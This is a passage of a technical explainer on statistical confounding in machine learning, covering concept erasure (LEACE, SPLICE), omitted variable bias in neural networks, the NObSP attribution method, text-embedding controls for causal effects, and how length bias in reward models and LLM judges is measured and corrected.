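*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, a later variant of LEACE designed to remove the same directions while leaving the covariance between the features and the task label unchanged. Of all corrections that do both, SPLICE makes the smallest change. Doing both is possible unless the directions that covary with C coincide with those that covary with the label.

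The extra condition often makes no difference. Holsteg and colleagues prove that if the analyst refits the last layer without regularisation, every projection that removes the same directions gives identical predictions. The refitted weights compensate for where the projection moved the remaining information. SPLICE and LEACE generally give different predictions only if the refit is regularised or if the last layer keeps its old weights, as when an analyst tests a language model without retraining it.

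### What a network learns when C is missing

Erasing C from the features doesn't undo what its absence did during training. A network that receives only X can reduce its error by using X to guess C. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, identify this with omitted variable bias. They assume that the effects add up:

E[Y | X, C] = β₀ + f_X(X) + f_C(C).

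Here f_X and f_C are unknown functions with mean zero. A network trained on X alone to minimise squared error approaches E[Y | X]. Averaging the equation over cases with the same X gives, apart from the constant β₀,

f_X(X) + E[f_C(C) | X].

The second term is the part of C's effect that X can predict. It is zero if X and C are independent. Otherwise, more training data doesn't reduce it.

For example, let Y = X + 4C and X = C + e, where C and e are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Half the variance of X comes from C, so E[C | X] = X/2. The network therefore learns

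X + 4 × X/2 = 3X,

although the effect of X on Y at fixed C is only X. Regressing C out of the output afterwards gives 3X − 3C = 3e. This is uncorrelated with C, and even independent of it, but it is three times too large. It also predicts Y worse than a constant does. Since Y = 5C + e, the mean squared error is 29 for 3e, 26 for always guessing zero and 25 for e.

Residualising both X and Y before fitting avoids the problem, because both residuals are e and the slope is 1. Residualising X and the network's output instead gives a slope of 3. Both slopes are correct, because raising X by one unit without changing C would raise the outcome by 1 and the network's output by 3.

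A slope of 3 correctly describes how the model responds to X, but it overstates the real effect of X, because two of the three units arise from X standing in for C. Regressing C out of the output does not remove those two units, so an output that is uncorrelated with C does not show that the network has stopped using X as a stand-in for C.

### Direct, mediated and residual effects

Regressing C out also changes which effect the analyst estimates. Pfeuffer and colleagues call f_X(X) the direct effect of X and split it into a mediated part, E[f_X(X) | C], which is the part C predicts, and a residual effect, which is the remainder. In the example, X splits into C and e.

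Whether to keep the mediated part depends on the purpose. Age changes the brain, and some of those changes may raise the risk of a disease. A doctor estimating that risk from a brain scan would want to keep them, while someone checking for unfair treatment by age might not. The mediated part is defined only statistically. The causal reading that its name suggests, in which C causes X, needs further assumptions, such as no unmeasured confounding.

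If an output has the same average at every value of C, it is at least as close, in mean square, to the residual effect as to the direct effect. Methods that remove the dependence on C therefore discard the mediated part, and often don't recover the residual effect. In the example, regressing C out gave 3e instead of e.

Adversarial training removes the dependence during training, by penalising the network whenever a second model can predict C from its output. In the idealised version that Pfeuffer and colleagues analyse, the network minimises its error among functions of X whose average does not vary with C. Omitted variable bias then disappears, because the direct effect of C no longer influences which function has the smallest error. But the network recovers the residual effect only if the mediated part can be computed from X. In the example it can't be, since X does not determine C. The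 only function of X that meets the condition is a constant, so the network learns nothing:

| Quantity in the example | Value |
|---|---|
| Direct effect of X | X |
| Mediated part | C |
| Residual effect | e |
| Output of a network trained on X alone | 3X |
| The same output with C regressed out | 3e |
| Output after ideal adversarial training | 0 |

Both methods recover the residual effect when C is visible in the input. For example, doctors often mark suspicious moles before photographing them, and a network can learn to use the mark. Suppose the input has two features, X₁ = C + e for the mole and X₂ = C for the mark, with Y = X₁ + 4C as before. An ordinary network can learn X₁ + 4X₂, and regressing C out of this leaves e. Adversarial training leads to X₁ − X₂, which also equals e.

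The network still uses the mark in both cases. In the first, the subtraction happens outside the network, so adding a mark to the photograph without changing the recorded C would still raise the corrected output by 4 for each unit of X₂. In the second, the network has to give the mark a weight of −1 to cancel the part of X₁ that comes from C.

### Separating the effect of X from the effect of C

Giving the network C as well, and training it to predict Y as the sum of a function of X and a function of C, may not solve the problem because of concurvity, the nonlinear version of the problem that correlated variables cause in linear regression. If some function of X equals some function of C, the model can add it to one effect and subtract it from the other without changing any prediction. With the visible mark, X₁ + 4X₂ and X₁ + 4C are the same in every photograph, so no amount of data can show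 which is right.

Even if C is not fully visible in X, a strong association makes the two effects hard to separate. Let ρ be the highest correlation that any function of X can have with any function of C. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that

error in f_X ≤ (error in predicting E[Y | X, C]) / (1 − ρ²),

where both errors are mean squares. In the example with X = C + e, ρ² is 1/2, so the error in the effect of X can be up to twice the prediction error. At ρ = 0.99 it can be about 50 times as large. A model that predicts very well may then still assign much of C's effect to X.

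Flexible networks have a further problem in finite samples. A large network can memorise its training cases, so it can reproduce the effect of C on those cases even if X and C are independent. The training error then doesn't determine how much of the fit is due to X and how much is due to C. More data can solve this, but a more flexible network needs more of it.

### Refitting the last layer

Pfeuffer and colleagues therefore estimate the two effects only in the last layer, which has far fewer weights than the whole network:

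1. Train a network on X alone, using one part of the data, and keep its learned features H.
2. On the rest of the data, fit Y as a constant plus a weighted sum of H plus a function of C. A ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights on H, keeps the weights stable when there are more features than cases.
3. Choose the λ that predicts best on separate validation data.
4. Swap the parts of the data and average the resulting models, which is cross-fitting.

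With H̃ and Ỹ for the learned features and the outcome after residualising on C, the weights are

w = (H̃ᵀH̃ + λI)⁻¹ H̃ᵀỸ.

This is the same residualised pair, but with learned features replacing the original ones and an added penalty. In the example, the network might learn the feature 3X. The refit would then give it a weight of 1/3, which restores the correct effect.

The method averages each prediction over all values of C in the training data, so that the prediction doesn't depend on a person's own value of C. An analyst who wants the residual effect can regress C out of the estimated effect of X at the end, after the omitted variable bias is gone.

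The guarantee covers only the last layer. Its weights converge to the best ones for the learned features as the sample grows, provided the function of C is flexible enough. If those features cannot represent the true effect of X, the refit cannot add what is missing. The refit also produces a new model, whose weights don't measure how strongly the original network relied on X. It does not change that reliance, which is 3 in the example.

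### Simulated images

Pfeuffer and colleagues tested the method against a known answer by generating small images containing three blobs. The covariate C influenced the brightness of the first two blobs but not the third. The outcome was the sum of the second blob's brightness, the third blob's brightness, an effect of C, and noise. The first blob had no effect on the outcome, but a network without access to C can lower its error by using that blob to estimate C.

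They trained each kind of model 50 times, with between 400 and 25,600 images. When the model left out C, the error in the estimated image effect levelled off as the sample grew, and it was larger when C had a stronger effect. Regressing C out afterwards did not solve this. With C in the last layer, the error kept shrinking and didn't depend on the strength of C's effect. Training the features and the effect of C together generally took more data to reach the same accuracy, and the results varied more with the size of the network.

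The simulations also show when the remedy fails:

- When C had a wave-shaped effect and the last layer allowed only a straight line, the bias in the image effect grew with the sample size. The network's features got better at capturing the part of C's effect that the line missed.
- When the brightness of the first blob was exactly C, the estimate of the direct effect did not converge, as the theory of concurvity predicts. The residual effect was still estimable.
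- When the models received a noisy measurement of C, part of the bias remained however large the sample was.

In the earlier example, suppose the analyst records C plus independent noise of variance 1. The best guess of C from X and the record is then a third of their sum, so the slope on X is 1 + 4/3, or about 2.33. Controlling for the noisy record removes only a third of the bias.

### Brain scans

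Pfeuffer and colleagues then used brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, to predict whether a person drinks heavily. They resampled the training data so that age was strongly related to drinking, and the test data so that it was not. A network that had learned to estimate age from the scan would therefore do worse on the test. In both sets they also made sex predict drinking, to provide a signal for the network to find. Each network had 5,000 training scans:

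| Training and correction | AUC on the age-balanced test |
|---|---|
| Age-balanced training data, no correction | 0.702 |
| Confounded training data, no correction | 0.614 |
| Age as an additional network input | 0.612 |
| Age regressed out of the output | 0.614 |
| Age regressed out of the features, last layer refitted | 0.624 |
| Age erased with LEACE, last layer refitted | 0.642 |
| Last layer refitted on age-balanced subsets | 0.672 |
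| Last layer refitted with age, same data for both stages | 0.635 |
| Last layer refitted with age, separate halves | 0.666 |
| Last layer refitted with age, cross-fitting in three parts | 0.686 |

Confounding by age lowered the AUC by 0.088. Refitting with age and cross-fitting recovered 0.072 of this, while LEACE recovered 0.028. Using the same data for both stages lost most of the benefit, even though the network then trained on twice as many scans as it did with separate halves.

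Regressing age out of the output had no effect. Where a prediction depended on age, the experimenters averaged it over the ages in the training data. Every person's output therefore received the same set of corrections. This left the ranking of people unchanged, and AUC measures only that ranking.

Refitting on age-balanced subsets came close to the best result, but it requires dividing age into groups and becomes impractical with many covariates, because each combination of groups needs enough cases.

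This is good evidence that the refit improves prediction when the link between age and drinking changes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the image, since nobody knows the true effect in real scans. Because sex supplied the signal, a network could also do well on this test by recognising male brains without detecting any effect of alcohol.

### Splitting a network's output by input

The same algebra can describe an existing network instead of correcting it. NObSP, which Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, developed, splits a network's output into one curve for each input feature plus a remainder for interactions:

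f(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d) + interactions.

The method assumes that the last layer is linear and that the inputs have mean zero, so that setting a feature to zero sets it to its average. For each feature k, it works as follows:

1. Run the network with feature k at its recorded values and all other features at zero. Call the learned features A.
2. Run it with feature k at zero and all other features at their recorded values. Call the learned features B.
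3. Regress both A and the network's ordinary output on B, and keep the residuals.
4. Regress the output residuals on the residuals of A. Applying the resulting weights to A gives the curve g_k.

Steps 3 and 4 apply the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem with B as the nuisance. Together they form an oblique projection, which isolates the part of the output attributed to A and removes anything in the span of B. An orthogonal projection onto A would count the overlap between A and B twice, once for feature k and once for the other features.

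Since the method explains f and never uses Y, it has no omitted variable bias to correct. For the network that learned 3X, it should return 3X. It also attributes nothing to a feature the network ignores, apart from a small error from the software's ridge penalty. If the network ignores feature k, setting that feature to zero does not change the output, so the ordinary output is a weighted sum of B plus a constant. Step 3 then leaves no output residual, and g_k is zero even if feature k is strongly correlated with a feature the network uses.

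However, a zero curve does not show that the network ignores a feature. In the earlier X·C example, both curves are zero and the interaction term contains the whole output. Caicedo and colleagues found the size of that term difficult to interpret.

Their main test used data generated by

y = |x₁| + x₂³ + exp(x₃) + sin(2x₄) + noise,

with a fifth feature that has no effect. They compared the curves from each method with the true ones, using R². NObSP scored 0.989, compared with 0.966 for KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and 0.922 for Integrated Gradients. The fifth feature received an average contribution of 0.009 from NObSP, 0.014 from KernelSHAP and 0.022 from Integrated Gradients.

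This test measures whether a method recovers the formula that generated the data, which is not quite the same as describing the network. If the network had learned a wrong curve, a method that reported that curve accurately would get a lower score. The formula also has no interactions between features, so the test omits the hardest case for a method that gives each feature its own curve.

Results on real data were less favourable. One check compared each feature's importance with how much the output changed when that feature was set to its average. Integrated Gradients did best on eight of nine datasets and tied for best on the ninth. Another check used pairs of real cases that differed mainly in one feature, and tested whether the explanation matched the change in the output. KernelSHAP did best on six datasets and NObSP on two, and KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients tied for best on the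 other.

NObSP also has an overlap problem. The curves are unique only if no pattern across the cases can be written as a weighted sum of both A and B separately. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row, and the network has one hidden unit for each but gives weight only to the first, so that f = x₁. As with the exact duplicates discussed earlier, step 3 leaves nothing to attribute to either feature. Both get a zero curve, and the entire output is assigned to the interaction term even though the network has no interactions.

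## Properties of text: when the controls already contain the feature

NObSP isolates a feature by setting the others to zero, but a network that takes raw text has no separate input for civility or length. Interventional attribution fails for the same reason, since nobody can set a comment's civility without changing its words.

An analyst testing whether such a network responds to civility has to compare different texts and control for their other differences. The usual control is an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes to summarise a text. Texts with similar content get similar embeddings, so comparing texts with nearly equal embeddings should hold the content fixed.

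Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* why controlling for a text's embedding often doesn't work. One of their datasets contains public comments from Californian council meetings, each labelled civil or uncivil. An embedding that captures a comment's topic, argument and tone also captures its civility. Let X be 1 for a civil comment and 0 for an uncivil one, and let H be the embedding. P(X = 1 | H) is then practically 0 or 1, so there are no civil and uncivil comments with the same embedding to compare, and overlap fails.

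A cruder embedding that captured only the topic would restore overlap between civil and uncivil comments. But civil comments may be better argued or more grammatical, and the cruder embedding would not control for those differences. The analyst has to choose between confounding and a lack of comparable texts.

### Generating texts to compare

Feldman and colleagues generate their own texts, in which they turn a chosen property up or down. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction d in the space of activations. The procedure is as follows:

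1. Find features whose activity differs between two labelled groups of texts, such as civil and uncivil comments. A researcher then picks the features that fit the question, for example one that responds to insults.
2. Ask the language model to reply to an existing comment. While it writes, replace its activations a with a + α‖a‖d, where ‖a‖ is the size of the activations and α sets the strength of the push. This is called steering.
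3. Measure how strongly each reply expresses the feature, using the average similarity between the activations and d.
4. Discard incoherent replies, then set X = 1 for the fifth of replies with the highest intensity and X = 0 for the fifth with the lowest.

They steered three language models at 25 strengths each and produced 607,500 texts.

Steering rarely changes one property alone. In one example, a resident asks the council to ban leaf blowers. Without steering, the model's reply is polite, supports the ban and has about 80 words. With the insults feature turned up, the reply is hostile, no longer supports the ban and has 35 words. If a network scored the two replies differently, it might be responding to the insults, the change of position or the length.

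### Residualising the controls on the feature

To control for such side effects without losing overlap, Feldman and colleagues remove X from the embedding. This reverses the usual order, in which the analyst subtracts from the feature of interest whatever the controls predict. Here the analyst subtracts from the controls whatever the feature predicts, one dimension at a time:

H̃ⱼ = Hⱼ − E[Hⱼ | X].

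Since X has only two values, this means subtracting each group's average from every dimension. The ordinary procedure with cross-fitting then uses H̃ as the nuisance covariates and allows the effect of X to vary with H̃.

Their theorem limits the error of this approach. Let C stand for everything in the text, apart from X, that affects the outcome. The theorem has three conditions:

- At every value of H̃, texts with X = 1 and texts with X = 0 both occur with at least some minimum probability.
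- At every value of H̃, the distributions of C in the two groups are at most δ apart. The distance is how far the texts of one group would have to move, on average, to match the other group.
- If X stays fixed, the expected outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance in C.

The error in the estimated effect is then at most 2Lδ. (Their proof in fact gives Lδ, which is half as large.)

The theorem takes δ as given, and the subtraction does not guarantee that δ is small. Suppose steering towards insults also makes a reply disagree more, so that disagreement is C = X + e, with e independent of X. A network scores only disagreement, f = C, and ignores insults. For simplicity, let the embedding be C itself. Controlling for C correctly shows that insults have no effect. But the average of C is one unit higher in the steered group, so residualising removes that difference and leaves H̃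 = e. Among replies with the same e, those with X = 1 score one point higher, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the network rewards or penalises insults. Here L and δ are both 1, so the error equals the upper bound in the proof.

In a linear regression, controlling for the residualised embedding always leaves the coefficient on X the same as with no controls, because the residualised embedding is uncorrelated with X. Nonlinear adjustment can still correct for differences between the groups in spread or shape, but residualising has removed the difference in averages, the most obvious kind of confounding, from the controls. The method therefore relies on steering that changes little besides X.

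In simulations with a true average effect of 5, residualising cut the error substantially:

| Model that wrote the texts | Average bias, full embedding | Average bias, residualised embedding | Average bias, first component dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

The last column shows a simpler alternative, which drops the direction along which the embeddings vary most. It did slightly better, because most of the information about X was in that direction. Residualising reduced the root-mean-square error in the effect for an individual text from about 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5.

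These figures are good evidence that controlling for the full embedding is a mistake, but not that the residualised embedding controls for side effects. Feldman and colleagues computed the simulated outcomes from X and the residualised embedding, so nothing that the subtraction removed could affect them. The problem in the disagreement example therefore could not arise in the simulations.

The figures also leave out features that responded poorly to steering. For those features, the average bias with Qwen was 379 after residualising, compared with 1.78 for the full embedding and 0.8 after dropping the first component. An analyst should therefore check how well steering worked before trusting the estimate.

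To study a network, the analyst feeds it the generated texts and uses its output f as the outcome. If the average output differs between the two groups by more than chance would explain, the network is responding to something that differs between them. Attributing the difference in output to X requires a separate argument that the other differences between the groups don't affect the output.

### When an embedding is an adequate control

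The opposite worry is that an embedding leaves out some of the content. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) works out when controlling for an embedding is the same as controlling for what a text is about. The analysis assumes that each document is a mixture of K topics, such as 70% sport and 30% finance, and that each topic has its own word frequencies. A document's embedding is the average of its words' vectors.

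If cₖ is the average word vector for topic k and θₖ is that topic's share of the document, the expected embedding is

μ = θ₁c₁ + θ₂c₂ + … + θ_K c_K.

Controlling for μ is the same as controlling for the topic shares if no two mixtures have the same μ. This requires at least K − 1 dimensions, since the K shares add up to 1. Suppose three topics sit at 0, 1 and 2 in a one-dimensional embedding. A document entirely about the second topic then has the same embedding as one split evenly between the first and the third.

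Besides having enough dimensions, the embedding must recover the mixture, which means putting different mixtures in different places. If the three topics sit at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), for example, the embedding has two dimensions but the same two documents still coincide. Freyaldenhoven proves that one embedding built directly from word co-occurrence recovers the mixture. For pretrained embeddings, this is an assumption. The theory does not cover embeddings from transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, because they are not averages of fixed word vectors.

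The result is exact only for the expected embedding. The average over a document's N words differs from μ by an error that shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2), so some confounding remains in short texts even when the other conditions hold.

An embedding that satisfies all this is a valid control only if the topic shares capture all the confounding and overlap holds once they are known. If the share of a "courtesy" topic determines a text's civility, overlap fails. With length, the first condition can fail instead. In this model a document's expected embedding doesn't depend on its number of words, so long and short texts with the same topics can still be compared. But a correct answer and a wrong one made of the same words in a different order also have the same embedding, so the embedding cannot control for quality.

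### Selecting features within groups

So far the analyst has started with a property in mind. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, instead look for properties that distinguish two collections of texts, such as speeches by Republicans and Democrats. Their controls are simple labels such as the topic or the year, which usually leave plenty of variation in language within each group. They represent each text by its sparse autoencoder features, select the most predictive ones with the lasso, and have a language model describe them.

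Ignoring group labels can produce misleading features. For example, language about national parks helps predict an American politician's party, but only because public land is unevenly distributed across states. One remedy is to subtract each group's average from both the features and the outcome, which gives the residualised pair with the group label as C. Xu and colleagues also give texts from rare groups more weight so a large group doesn't dominate the selection. The interaction model instead keeps the original features and adds the product of each feature and each label, so a feature can have a different effect in each group.

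They tested the methods on summaries of bills from the US Congress, from which they built pairs of collections with known differences. In the first test, the differences to be found concerned social policy, and bills on social policy were scarce in one collection. In the second, the differences reversed direction in 2011, so that a subtopic typical of one collection before that year was typical of the other afterwards. The scores below measure how closely the descriptions matched the true differences when applied to new texts, with 1 for a perfect match:

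| Method | Scarce group | Reversed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso without labels | 0.235 | 0.362 |
| Group averages subtracted | 0.429 | 0.398 |
| Group averages subtracted, rare groups weighted up | 0.605 | 0.335 |
| Interaction model | 0.226 | 0.576 |
| Examples chosen using the true differences | 0.682 | 0.788 |

Subtracting group averages recovered much of what the plain lasso missed in the first test, and adding the weights produced a further gain almost as large. Neither helped significantly when the direction reversed, because the positive and negative slopes cancel, as in the X·C example. The interaction model handled the reversal but did no better than the plain lasso in the first test. It has many more coefficients to estimate, and the product of a rarely active feature and a rare label is almost always zero.

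An analyst therefore needs some idea of whether effects reverse before choosing a method, and should look at the groups separately where possible. The evidence from real data is thin. Experts on congressional speeches and on classroom transcripts rated the descriptions found only by the weighted method as more helpful than those found only by the plain lasso (3.10 against 2.50 on a five-point scale), but the comparison covers only five descriptions from each method.

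The same methods could search for features that predict a network's verdicts. Any features they find would be candidates to test, because a feature that predicts the verdict within every group may still be a proxy for something the labels don't record.

### Do reward models and judges favour length?

People most often suspect length of influencing automated judges (language models that compare or grade answers) and reward models. The raw association between length and preference is often strong. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, and the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a clear winner.

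Human preferences offer a rough control for quality. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than human annotators did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more, while Qwen2.5 7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. When the annotators rated two responses as equal and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. Comparing tied responses is more informative than the raw association, but they can still differ in style, detail or formatting, and a judge may respond to any of these.

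### Regressing length out of the scores

A common remedy is to predict the score from length and subtract the prediction. Older versions often assume a linear relationship, but *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve with a small model. *CoLD* (2025), which deals with models that score each step of a mathematical solution, combines a length penalty with a learned estimate of the reward due to verbose style, such as redundant phrasing.

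A better curve cannot solve the main problem, which is that good answers are often longer. Let C be the quality of an answer and X = C + e its length, where C and e are independent and normal with variance 1. Suppose the reward model scores quality perfectly and ignores length, so f = C. The best prediction of the score from length is X/2, and no curve does better. Subtracting it gives

f − X/2 = C − (C + e)/2 = (C − e)/2.

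The analyst would take the slope of 1/2 as evidence of a length bias, although the model has none. The corrected score does have one. Adding a unit of length without improving the answer now lowers it by half a point. It is uncorrelated with length, as intended, but only because it penalises length at fixed quality. (Subtraction also leaves nonlinear traces, as Spangher and colleagues found in preference scores.)

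The sign can also be wrong in practice. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, describe Skywork-Llama-8B as one of several recent reward models that penalise verbosity. Yet its scores on RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models, correlated positively with length (rank correlation 0.267). Regressing length out of those scores would lower them more for long answers and probably make the penalty worse. The two findings come from different collections of answers, which is part of the difficulty because the correlation depends on the collection.

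A correction for length can also fit a collection of answers to many questions but fail among answers to the same question, because the relation between length and score may be different there. This matters because a reward model usually ranks several answers to the same question during training.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a term to the reward model's training objective to discourage length bias, so nothing has to be subtracted from the model's scores. It reports better results than a standard reward model with a length penalty. But this method produces a new model and doesn't measure how much the old one relied on length.

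### Rewriting answers to change their length

Changing the length of an answer and scoring it again is closer to the definition of reliance. Zarei and colleagues had the summarising models revise their summaries until each was about a tenth as long as its article. The average length gap between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary won 57% of the time, down from 74%. Length, or something that came with it, explains much of the original preference. The extra words may have carried extra facts, though, and equalising length would remove that advantage too.

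*Judging the Judges* (2026) tries to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness, using 50 pairs of a base answer and a longer version meant to add no new facts. On a scale where zero means no preference, three judges favoured the longer version, by 0.40 (a model labelled Pro), 0.44 (Llama) and 0.24 (Flash). Claude slightly favoured the shorter one, at −0.12. The same judges also detected missing content, choosing a complete answer over a truncated one with accuracies between 0.88 and 1.00. A test with truncated answers alone could not have distinguished a judge that prefers complete answers from one that prefers long ones.

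Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, where they could check that a longer answer was still correct. They compared an incorrect answer to each problem with a correct one (171 words on average), and then with a padded version of the correct one (477 words on average). A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with the short version but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models showed the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one, perhaps because their developers had trained them on data selected to remove length bias.

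They then used the same pairs to correct the models. They took the difference between the average activations for padded and short answers as a direction and removed it from the last layer. On RewardBench2, this lowered the DeBERTa model's rank correlation between score and length from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Both answers in each pair are correct and address the same problem, so the direction is less likely than a regression slope to include quality.

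For open-ended questions, Fein and colleagues computed a new direction from a separate set of such questions. The average size of the correlation across the five models, measured among 64 answers to the same question, then fell from 0.10 to 0.04. This was better than the result of an earlier method, which fits one relation between length and score for all questions.

All these tests depend on the rewrites. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may also correct its spelling and tidy its layout. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. To measure the effect of length on a short answer, they do the following:

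1. Ask a language model to make the answer longer and change nothing else.
2. Ask it to make the result shorter again.
3. Compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original.

Both rewrites have been through the language model, so improvements such as corrected spelling should appear in both and cancel. In one of the paper's examples, a film review full of typing errors scored −7.6. Rewriting it so that it no longer began with a vowel should have made no difference, but the model also fixed the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. When the model rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore correctly shows no effect of the first letter, while comparing the original with the first rewrite would have attributed the two-point rise to it.

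For several leading reward models, this method gave much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also print the scores of eight randomly chosen answers before and after rewriting for length. Averaging these gives an effect of 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double one, on scores of around 0.1. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but in this sample most of the apparent benefit of length came from other changes made in rewriting.

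Rewriting twice cancels the unintended changes only if they are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to that of length. The first condition is hard to meet for length, because a model that lengthens an answer may add facts, and one that shortens it may delete them. The longer rewrite would then always contain more information, and rewriting twice would not cancel that difference. The padded mathematics answers avoid part of the problem because both versions are correct, but the answers to most questions are harder to check. For those, someone has to compare the facts in the two rewrites before attributing a difference in score to length.
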